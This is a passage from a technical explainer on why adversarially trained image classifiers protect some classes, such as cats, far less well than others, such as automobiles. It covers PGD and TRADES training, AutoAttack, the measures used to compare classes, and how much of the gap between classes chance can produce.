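# Differences in robust accuracy between classes in adversarially trained image classifiers

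## Adversarial training and accuracy measured one class at a time

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make a network mislabel it even when a person sees no difference. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the network on pictures altered in this way. It protects some classes better than others. A network may withstand attacks on most pictures of cars but on very few pictures of cats, even when its training set held equal numbers of both. Researchers usually report one accuracy figure for all classes together, which hides these differences.

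### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Take a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $h_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. An adversarial example is a picture $x'$ that lies close to $x$ but for which $h_\theta(x') \neq y$. "Close" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Most of the work on class differences measures distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image:

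$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon .$$

A digital colour image holds three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image at once.

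Changes of this size can completely defeat an undefended network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, lists a network with standard training, which uses only unmodified images. The network correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

### How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial example

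The attack behind most of the results on class differences is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It requires full access to the network's weights. It also uses the network's loss $\ell$, normally the cross-entropy, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting pixels:

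1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original, or that has left the valid range.
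5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

One pass through the loop, in symbols, is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x_t), y))\big).$$

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives this formula for the basic iterative method, which is similar to PGD but has no random start, and sets $\alpha$ to $0.15\,\epsilon$ in most experiments. With a budget of 8 levels, each step is 1.2 levels, so a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit on the seventh step. PGD-20 means PGD run for 20 steps.

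### Training against the attack

Madry and colleagues turned PGD into a training method. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, write the objective, for $n$ training images, as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'_i), y_i\big).$$

In the formula, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted change to a training image could cause, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to every update, so the method takes much more computation than standard training.

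TRADES, the other common method, keeps the clean images in the loss and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{K}\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_\theta(x'_i)\big) \Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. It is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the clean and the altered image. The penalty depends only on how much the prediction changes and does not use the correct label. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this stability matters relative to accuracy on clean images, and $\beta = 0$ gives standard training.

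A larger $\beta$ should therefore lower clean accuracy and raise robustness, but robustness does not always rise. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with $\beta$ from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under attack peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and fell to 70.69% by $\beta = 6$.

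Both objectives average the loss over all images with equal weight and have no term for classes, so a training run can reach a low average loss by doing very well on some classes and poorly on others.

### Clean, robust and class-wise accuracy

Suppose the test set has $N$ images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, and let $x'_i$ be the image that the attack returns for $x_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is

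$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

and robust accuracy counts only the images that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h_\theta(x'_i) = y_i\big].$$

Class-wise robust accuracy, $A_{\text{rob}}(c)$, is the same count restricted to images whose true label is $c$, divided by $N_c$. When every class has the same number of test images, overall robust accuracy is the mean of the class-wise accuracies. Ten classes at 50% each give a mean of 50%, and so do five classes at 80% and five at 20%.

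Per-class accuracy groups images by their true label. If a network classifies too many animals as dogs, its accuracy on dogs will be high partly for that reason, and the errors will lower its accuracy on the other animals.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the robust error of a class into standard error, the share of images misclassified without any attack, and boundary error, the share classified correctly until an attack changes the prediction. A class with low clean accuracy therefore has low robust accuracy too, even if attacks flip none of its correct predictions.

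### What AutoAttack adds

When PGD fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist, and another step size or loss might have found it. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. AutoAttack tightens the bound by running four attacks with fixed settings and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD-DLR does the same with a loss built from differences between the network's class scores. This loss stays useful when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps the ones that help the attack, without using gradients.

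The gradient-free attack is included because some network designs make gradients uninformative without making the network any harder to fool. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a classifier with internal discontinuities and warns that a naive evaluation of such a design would give a false sense of security.

The *robustbench* page on Ecosyste.ms, a copy of the leaderboard's own documentation, includes a small worked example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labels 46 of the unaltered images correctly. It labels 29 correctly under a simple PGD attack and 27 under APGD-CE. Applying APGD-DLR next reduces that to 26.

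The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies from model to model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracies under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. Across eleven classifiers, the AutoAttack figure is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower. A PGD figure for one model is therefore not directly comparable with an AutoAttack figure for another, and both are common in the literature on class differences.

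AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench ranks it by the lower number.

### The datasets

Three collections of labelled photographs supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | Image size in pixels | Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget |
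|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | 50 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 4/255 |

Six of the CIFAR-10 classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). CIFAR-100 has a formal grouping of 20 superclasses with five classes each. For ImageNet, researchers test on the public validation set because the organisers never released the labels of the official test set.

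Both CIFAR datasets are exactly balanced, and ImageNet is nearly so. Low accuracy on a class that is rare in the training data is easily explained by the network having seen too few examples. Rarity cannot explain low accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class, and it can explain little on ImageNet, where most classes have close to the maximum of 1,300 images. Tian and colleagues point out that robustness researchers paid little attention to individual classes because the usual benchmarks appeared balanced.

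Classes with equal numbers of images can still differ in difficulty. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that "cat" has the lowest accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a network trained in the ordinary way and tested without an attack.

### Why the average can mislead

In October 2020, two groups reported large accuracy gaps between classes under adversarial training. Xu and colleagues found 67% robust accuracy for "automobile" and 17% for "cat" in the same network, and named the problem "robust fairness". *GF-Score* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness by class, credits the other group, Benz and colleagues, with the first empirical account.

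Average robust accuracy describes attacks on test images chosen at random, but a real attacker may be able to choose the image and would do best to pick one from the class where attacks succeed most often. Against such an attacker, the accuracy of the weakest class matters more than the average. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose traffic-sign recogniser performs well overall but is inaccurate and easy to fool on a few particular signs, which would leave the car unsafe despite the good average.

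### Where average robustness stands

Many of the class-wise measurements come from models several years old, whose overall accuracy is well below the current best. RobustBench compares models on a common scale. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry was WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million added synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 entry was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. The top ImageNet entry was a vision transformer, a network built on attention layers instead of convolutions, from *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

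Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and at least two papers report higher AutoAttack accuracy than its top models. Wu and colleagues did so on both CIFAR datasets with vision transformers and TRADES, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) did so on ImageNet with a model of about a billion parameters. The table compares these results with the top models and with the average that Bunzel computed over all the robust models on each leaderboard.

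| Dataset and budget | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Higher result off the leaderboard | Mean robust accuracy of listed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 74.97% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.07% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 71.0% | 46.69% |

On the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the original PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues scores 44.04% and the original TRADES network scores 53.08%. Both are mid-sized WideResNet-34-10 models. Much of the class-wise work uses the smaller PreActResNet-18, whose best entry reaches 58.50% with the help of 100 million synthetic images. The leaderboard does not break these figures down by class. A breakdown would hardly be feasible for ImageNet, where the evaluation uses 5,000 images, an average of five per class, according to Ecosyste.ms.

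## How the gap is measured, and how far chance can produce one

A class-wise evaluation gives ten accuracies on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. To compare networks, researchers reduce each list to one or two numbers, and the choice of numbers can change which network looks more even across classes. The accuracies are also estimates from a limited set of test images, so some gap appears even between equally robust classes.

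### The measures and their formulas

Let $a_c$ be the accuracy of class $c$, $K$ the number of classes and $\bar a$ the mean of the class accuracies. The best-to-worst gap is

$$G = \max_c a_c - \min_c a_c .$$

Tian and colleagues report it under the name "maximum class-wise discrepancy". It depends on two classes and ignores the rest. The class-wise variance uses them all:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} (a_c - \bar a)^2 .$$

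Tian and colleagues report the variance $V$ alongside the gap. It is also the fairness measure in Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, and in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025). Its square root, the standard deviation $S = \sqrt{V}$, is easier to read because it is in percentage points, like the gap.

The relative standard deviation divides by the mean:

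$$R = \frac{S}{\bar a} .$$

The paper that introduced RobustBench uses this measure. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also use it, and call it the normalized standard deviation.

Worst-class accuracy is simply $\min_c a_c$. Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report it for CIFAR-10, as do Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, a paper on a training method that adjusts its settings for each class. With many classes and few test images the minimum becomes unreliable, so Zhao and colleagues switch to worst-10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Sort the classes from weakest to strongest, $a_{(1)} \le a_{(2)} \le \dots \le a_{(K)}$, and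 average the lowest tenth:

$$W_{10\%} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{(j)}, \qquad m = K/10 .$$

Wei and colleagues average the worst 20% on Tiny-ImageNet, so their figures there are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

Papers also report variance in different units. Tian and colleagues work in percentage points, and the variance for their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is 224.3 squared points. Ma and colleagues work on a scale from 0 to 1 and print variances in hundredths, so the same spread would appear in their tables as 2.24. Either way, the standard deviation is 15.0 points. Wei and colleagues report a "variance" of 0.17 for TRADES with averaged weights and 0.15 for their own method, CFA. These cannot be variances, because with a mean near 50% and no class below about 24%, the largest possible variance on the 0-to-1 scale is about 0.13. If they are instead standard deviations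 of 17 and 15 points, they agree with those implied by Zhao and colleagues' tables for TRADES and CFA.

### How the measures disagree

Take two invented networks with four classes each.

| Network | Class accuracies | Gap | Variance | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40% | 30 | 125 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 10% |
| B | 40, 50, 60, 70% | 30 | 125 | 11.2 | 0.20 | 40% |

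Network B's robust accuracy is 30 points higher than network A's in every class, so the two networks have the same gap, variance and standard deviation. B's relative standard deviation is less than half of A's because its mean is more than twice as high. The gap in both networks is 30 points, which means that they classify 30 more of every 100 attacked images correctly in their best class than in their worst. The ratio between those classes differs a lot. A is right four times as often in its best class as in its worst, and B only 1.75 times as often.

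The relative measure can rank the same two networks differently depending on whether it is calculated from accuracies or from error rates, which Xu and colleagues use. A's errors are 90, 80, 70 and 60%, with a relative standard deviation of 0.15. B's errors range from 60 down to 30%, which gives 0.25, so A now looks more even than B. The gap and the variance are the same for errors as for accuracies.

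Absolute measures fail in a different case, when every class has 0% robust accuracy, as is typical of a network with standard training. The gap and variance are then both zero, so the network counts as perfectly even. Its relative standard deviation is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, and Zhao and colleagues report it as a dash.

Disagreements are milder in real networks. The table uses three WideResNet-32-10 networks that Tian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with PGD. HE is hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training that normalises the network's features and weights. The relative standard deviations are computed from Tian and colleagues' figures.

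| Training method | Mean robust accuracy | Gap | Variance | Relative standard deviation | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 52.1% | 46.3 | 224.3 | 0.29 | 25.3% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 51.1 | 263.6 | 0.29 | 29.4% |
| HE | 60.7% | 44.8 | 224.8 | 0.25 | 34.5% |

TRADES has a larger gap and variance than PGD adversarial training, but the same relative standard deviation and a better worst class, so whether it is "fairer" depends on the measure. HE and PGD adversarial training have almost the same variance, but HE's worst class scores 9 points higher.

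HE's figures also depend heavily on the attack. Tian and colleagues built a version of PGD that rescales the network's outputs before computing gradients. Against HE, this version lowered mean accuracy to 50.4%, raised the variance to 363.5 and widened the gap to 54.1 points. Ordinary PGD had understated the differences between classes because its attacks failed most often on the weak ones.

### The error in one class and the gap it creates

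Treat the test images of a class as a random sample of all the pictures that could belong to it. If the network's true accuracy on the class is $p$ and the sample holds $n$ images, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For a class with 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, the standard error is 1.6 points. The measured accuracy falls within 3.2 points of the true accuracy about 95 times in 100.

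Even if every class has the same true accuracy, the measured accuracies will differ by chance. The gap between the highest and the lowest tends to grow with the number of classes, because having more classes makes large errors in both directions more likely. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gap is 3.08 standard errors with 10 classes, 5.02 with 100 and 6.48 with 1,000.

| Dataset | Test images per class | Assumed accuracy of every class | Standard error | Gap expected by chance |
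|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 points | 4.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22% | 4.1 points | 21 points |
| ImageNet | 50 | 30% | 6.5 points | 42 points |

The normal curve is a rough fit for 50 images, but the exact binomial calculation for ImageNet gives a similar gap of 41 points, with the weakest of the 1,000 identical classes at about 11% and the strongest at about 52%.

Chance accounts for little of the gap on CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained network's gap of 46.3 points is more than nine times what chance would produce if all classes were equally robust, and its standard error is about 2 points. On ImageNet, a gap of 40 points across all classes would not be evidence of a real difference. The gap that chance produces also depends on how many classes are compared. Tian and colleagues found a gap of up to 80 points on ImageNet among only twelve randomly chosen classes, where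 chance would produce a gap of about 21 points at 30% accuracy.

These figures assume that the attack ran on the full test set. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluations often use a subset. A subset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has about 100 per class. At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error for each class is then 5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between equally robust classes.

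### Why the weakest class looks weaker than it is

Averaged over possible test sets, the measured accuracy of each class equals its true accuracy, but the lowest measured accuracy is too low. Let $w$ be the class with the lowest true accuracy. The lowest measured accuracy is never higher than the measured accuracy of $w$, and it is lower whenever another class happens to score below $w$. Its average is therefore below the true accuracy of $w$. By the same argument, the highest measured accuracy is too high on average, so the measured gap is on average larger than the true one.

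The size of the bias depends on how many classes have true accuracies close to the lowest. It is negligible on CIFAR-10, where the second-weakest class in the PGD-trained network of Tian and colleagues is 11 points above the weakest, far too large a gap for sampling error to reverse their order. ImageNet has many more classes that could be the weakest. A class with a true accuracy of 10% has about one chance in 200 of scoring zero on 50 images. If 100 classes had that accuracy, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one scored zero, and the reported worst-class accuracy of 0% would then be 10 points too low.

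Worst-10% accuracy reduces the random error because, on CIFAR-100, it averages over ten classes, or 1,000 images. Most of the bias remains because the same noisy results determine which ten classes are averaged. If all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 22%, the ten lowest measured accuracies would average about 15%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for groups of people, but the same statistics apply to image classes. They simulated 5,000 individuals divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, setting each group's true accuracy and drawing results from the binomial model. All six measures they tried, including the gap and the variance, were too high on average. The excess grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller.

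For the variance, the excess has an exact formula. If $\hat V$ is the measured variance with $K-1$ in place of $K$ in the denominator, and $\sigma_c$ is the standard error of class $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \sigma_c^2 .$$

The average squared standard error can be subtracted from the measured variance between classes to correct for chance. Lum and colleagues tested this correction on 100 groups of 50, the number of images per class in the ImageNet validation set. Every group had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. By the standard error formula, the uncorrected estimate would average 32 squared points, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The corrected estimates centred on zero.

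None of the class-robustness papers discussed here reports this correction, but it is easy to apply to their tables. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it reduces the variance between classes by about 2 of 224 squared points. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in Zhao and colleagues' results, it removes about 14 of 265, and the relative standard deviation falls from 0.75 to 0.73. Chance therefore explains about 1% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. Chance affects the variance much less than the gap because noise adds only the average squared error to the variance, while the gap reflects the two most extreme errors.

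Error bars on the variance need more care. A common method, the bootstrap, draws images at random, with replacement, from each class's test images, recomputes the measure, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The original test set already contains sampling noise, and redrawing from it adds more. With 100 groups of 50 and true accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90%, Lum and colleagues found that these "95%" intervals contained the true variance in 15.4% of trials. Subtracting the noise once raised this to 67.6%, and subtracting roughly twice the squared standard error, to account for both sources of noise, raised it to 94.9%.

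### Worst-class accuracy jumps between epochs

Chance comes from training as well as from the test set, and the network changes with every epoch (one pass through the training images). Wei and colleagues followed a PGD adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy after each epoch. Between epochs 101 and 120, where overall robustness peaks, worst-class accuracy often moved by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while overall robust accuracy moved by less than 1 point.

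| Epoch | Overall robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 53.2% | 23.5% |
| 110 | 52.6% | 28.1% |

Sampling error cannot explain jumps of that size, since a class at 25% has a standard error of 1.4 points and the test images are the same each time. The network must be classifying images of the weak class differently. A likely reason is that a small shift in the boundary between two similar classes greatly changes the accuracy of both, in opposite directions, and leaves the average almost unchanged. When Tian and colleagues reduced the TRADES penalty for dogs alone, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, while accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%.

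Researchers normally save the network after each epoch and report the saved version, or checkpoint, with the highest overall robust accuracy. In this run that is epoch 108, but another checkpoint has robust accuracy 4.6 points higher in the worst class and 0.6 points lower overall. Wei and colleagues instead choose the checkpoint with the highest sum of overall and worst-class robust accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues do the same for every method they compare. Given identical training runs, a paper that uses this rule will tend to report higher worst-class robust accuracy than one that chooses by overall robust accuracy.

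The rule can also favour a lucky checkpoint. If the same images are used to select the checkpoint and compute its final score, it is selected partly because its errors on those images happened to be favourable. Separate validation images avoid this, but there are seldom many. For one component of their method, Wei and colleagues set aside 2% of the training images, or 100 per class. The component averages the weights of successive checkpoints and leaves out any whose worst-class accuracy on those images is below 20%. At 20% the standard error is 4 points, so the filter is coarse. It still steadied the run, and adjacent epochs then differed by less than 1 point.

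### Differences between runs and between papers

Wei and colleagues are also the main source on how much results vary between repeated training runs. They trained a PreActResNet-18 five times with each method and tested it with AutoAttack. The figures are means and standard deviations across the five runs. FRL is the class-balancing method of Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Overall, selected checkpoint | Worst class, selected checkpoint | Overall, last epoch | Worst class, last epoch |
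|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.7 ± 0.5% | 20.1 ± 1.3% | 43.0 ± 0.4% | 15.5 ± 1.8% |
| TRADES | 48.3 ± 0.3% | 21.7 ± 0.5% | 46.9 ± 0.3% | 18.5 ± 1.3% |
| FRL | 45.9 ± 0.3% | 25.4 ± 2.0% | 44.7 ± 0.2% | 23.1 ± 0.8% |

Worst-class accuracy varies more between runs than overall accuracy in every row, and its standard deviation is nearly 7 times as large for FRL's selected checkpoints. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the differences between methods in how much their results vary mean little. All five runs used the same test images, so the spread reflects differences in training and leaves out most of the sampling error, which is another 1.3 points for a class with 20% accuracy.

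Results from different papers vary more. Three groups trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the same two methods and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Source | PGD adversarial training, overall | PGD adversarial training, worst class | TRADES, overall | TRADES, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 46.7% | 20.1% | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| Yue and colleagues | 46.1% | 17.4% | 49.0% | 21.2% |
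| Zhao and colleagues | 46.4% | 16.8% | 48.2% | 25.9% |

The overall figures agree to within 1 point. The worst-class figures differ by 3.3 points for PGD adversarial training and by 4.7 for TRADES, and the advantage of TRADES in the worst class ranges from 1.6 to 9.1 points. Wei and Zhao used the same checkpoint rule, so the rule cannot fully explain these differences. Small differences in architecture and training schedule probably contribute, as does variation between runs.

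If two methods are each run once, and their results vary between runs as much as those of PGD adversarial training, their worst-class accuracies would have to differ by nearly 4 points for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. With the smaller variation of TRADES, 1.4 points would be enough. Zhao and colleagues report that their method beats the best alternative by 1.5 points on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, but they don't report how much results vary across runs, so the lead could be real or could come from the choice of random seed. The 46-point gap between the best and worst classes is far too large for either kind of noise to explain.

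## Robust accuracy by class on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training and reported 67% accuracy on automobiles and 17% on cats under a PGD attack at 8/255. On unmodified images, the same network scored 93% on automobiles and 65% on cats, so it was already much less accurate on cats before any attack.

Xu and colleagues report that cats had 34.8% standard error (mistakes on clean images) and a further 47.9% boundary error (correct predictions that the attack changed). Automobiles had 6.1% and 28.2%, which puts their robust accuracy at 65.7%, slightly below the headline figure. Standard error therefore accounts for about 29 points of the 48-point difference in robust error, and boundary error for about 20. These figures understate how vulnerable cats are to the attack, because it can only flip images that the network classified correctly, and the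 network classified fewer cats correctly. PGD flipped 73% of the correctly classified cats, 54% of the dogs, 37% of the ships and 30% of the automobiles.

### All ten classes under PGD

Tian and colleagues reported the robust accuracy of every class for a larger network, WideResNet-32-10, under PGD-20 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Class | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | Difference in points |
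|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | +4.0 |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | +9.0 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | −1.3 |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | +4.1 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | +3.9 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | +5.3 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | +1.9 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | +7.4 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | +8.7 |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | −1.2 |
| Mean | 52.1% | 56.3% | +4.2 |

With PGD adversarial training, robust accuracy is below 40% for bird, cat, deer and dog, and between 57% and 72% for the other six classes. The average of 52.1% does not describe any single class well, since even the closest, frog, is more than 5 points higher. With TRADES, the same four classes have the lowest robust accuracy, and the gap between dog and frog is 15 points.

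### Is TRADES less equal?

Robust accuracy is less equal across classes under TRADES than under the other method, with a higher variance and a larger gap between automobiles and cats (about 51 points against 46). The gap is larger because accuracy is 9 points higher for automobiles under TRADES but only 4 points higher for cats. Eight of the ten classes, including cats, do better under TRADES, and the decreases for birds and trucks are smaller than the standard error of a single class accuracy.

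An absolute measure penalizes TRADES for that extra gain on automobiles. If a TRADES network had the class accuracies in the table but did no better on automobiles than PGD adversarial training, its gap would shrink to 42 points. By this measure, it would be more equal than either real network, though no more accurate on any class than the real TRADES network.

The relative standard deviation of the class accuracies is 0.29 for both methods, but that of the error rates rises from 0.31 to 0.37 with TRADES. TRADES eliminates about one in three of the successful attacks on automobiles (from 28.4% to 19.4%) but only about one in eighteen of those on cats (from 74.7% to 70.6%). Its benefits are therefore uneven, but the larger gap does not mean that the weak classes are worse off. Anyone who calls TRADES "less equal" should probably also report the cat accuracy.

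The comparison also relies on one set of published accuracies per method. The difference between the two gaps is about 5 points, and sampling error in the test images alone gives it a standard error of nearly 3 points if the two networks' errors are independent. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty, so the evidence that TRADES widens the gap is suggestive at best.

Besides HE, the variant that normalises features and weights, Tian and colleagues tested MART, which penalises changed predictions more heavily on images the network is unsure of or gets wrong. Under PGD, MART reaches 58.2% on average and 35.4% on cats, with a gap of about 43 points. Like HE, it looks better than both methods in the table, but much of that advantage disappears under a stronger attack.

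### The gap under weaker and stronger attacks

The same networks give very different gaps depending on how the attacker searches for adversarial examples. Besides PGD, Tian and colleagues ran four common attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step in the direction that raises the loss.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival.
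- The transfer attack makes its adversarial examples on a substitute network with standard training and then tries them on the robust one.
- The query attack has no access to gradients and searches by submitting images and reading the outputs.

The last row of the next table gives results for their modification of PGD. Automobile has the highest robust accuracy and cat the lowest in every row.

| Attack | Test images per class | PGD training: mean | PGD training: cat | PGD training: gap | TRADES: mean | TRADES: cat | TRADES: gap |
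|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1,000 | 80.2% | 68.3% | 19.4 | 82.0% | 68.0% | 24.2 |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 65.5% | 41.5% | 39.7 | 66.9% | 41.9% | 44.0 |
| CW | 200 | 57.1% | 37.7% | 41.8 | 59.4% | 38.5% | 47.0 |
| Query | 200 | 56.1% | 31.4% | 46.3 | 64.4% | 44.4% | 43.0 |
| PGD-20 | 1,000 | 52.1% | 25.3% | 46.3 | 56.3% | 29.4% | 51.1 |
| Temperature-PGD | 1,000 | 51.8% | 25.2% | 46.8 | 54.6% | 26.2% | 53.8 |

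A study that used only the transfer attack would report a gap of 19 points for a network whose gap under PGD is 46 points. The transfer attack rarely succeeds against an adversarially trained network, so the class accuracies measured with it mostly reflect the network's accuracy on clean images.

The step from FGSM to PGD-20 is more informative, because both attacks use the network's own gradients and the full test set. In the network with PGD adversarial training, accuracy falls by 16.2 percentage points for cats and 9.6 for automobiles. The relative difference is larger. Among images the network still classified correctly under FGSM, PGD-20 causes errors on 39% of cats and 12% of automobiles. Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks reduce accuracy mostly in the vulnerable classes, and suggest that many images in these classes lie so close to a decision boundary that a slightly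 better search can cross it. This holds as a tendency, but there are clear exceptions when the losses are measured in percentage points. Ships, a strong class, lose 15.4 points, while dogs, a weak class, lose only 10.8.

The CW and query rows are less reliable because they use 200 images per class, which gives the gap a standard error of more than 4 points. This is too imprecise to show whether the gap under CW differs from the gap under PGD. It is also too imprecise to confirm the one apparent reversal, where the gap for TRADES is slightly smaller under the query attack than under FGSM.

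### Where a better attack finds its extra successes

The modified attack, Temperature-PGD, changes how PGD chooses its direction. Let $z_c$ be the network's score for class $c$. The usual probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and normalising them, and the modified attack first divides every score by a temperature $T$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} .$$

With these probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $y$ is

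$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{c \neq y} p_c \,\big(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that raises the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one, weighted by that wrong class's probability. The factor $1/T$ in front has no effect because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but the temperature also changes the weights. If a cat picture has similar probabilities for dog, deer and frog, ordinary PGD moves in a compromise between the three directions and may not reach any of the class boundaries. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the most probable wrong class. When the score for dog exceeds the score for deer by 1, dog gets 2.7 times the weight of deer at $T = 1$ and 148 times at $T = 0.2$.

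Tian and colleagues found that the networks' probabilities were flattest for deer and cat, so the change should help these classes most. They tried values of $1/T$ from 2 to 50 on each network. The table compares ordinary PGD (left of each arrow) with the modified version at the listed setting. The relative standard deviations are calculated from their means and variances.

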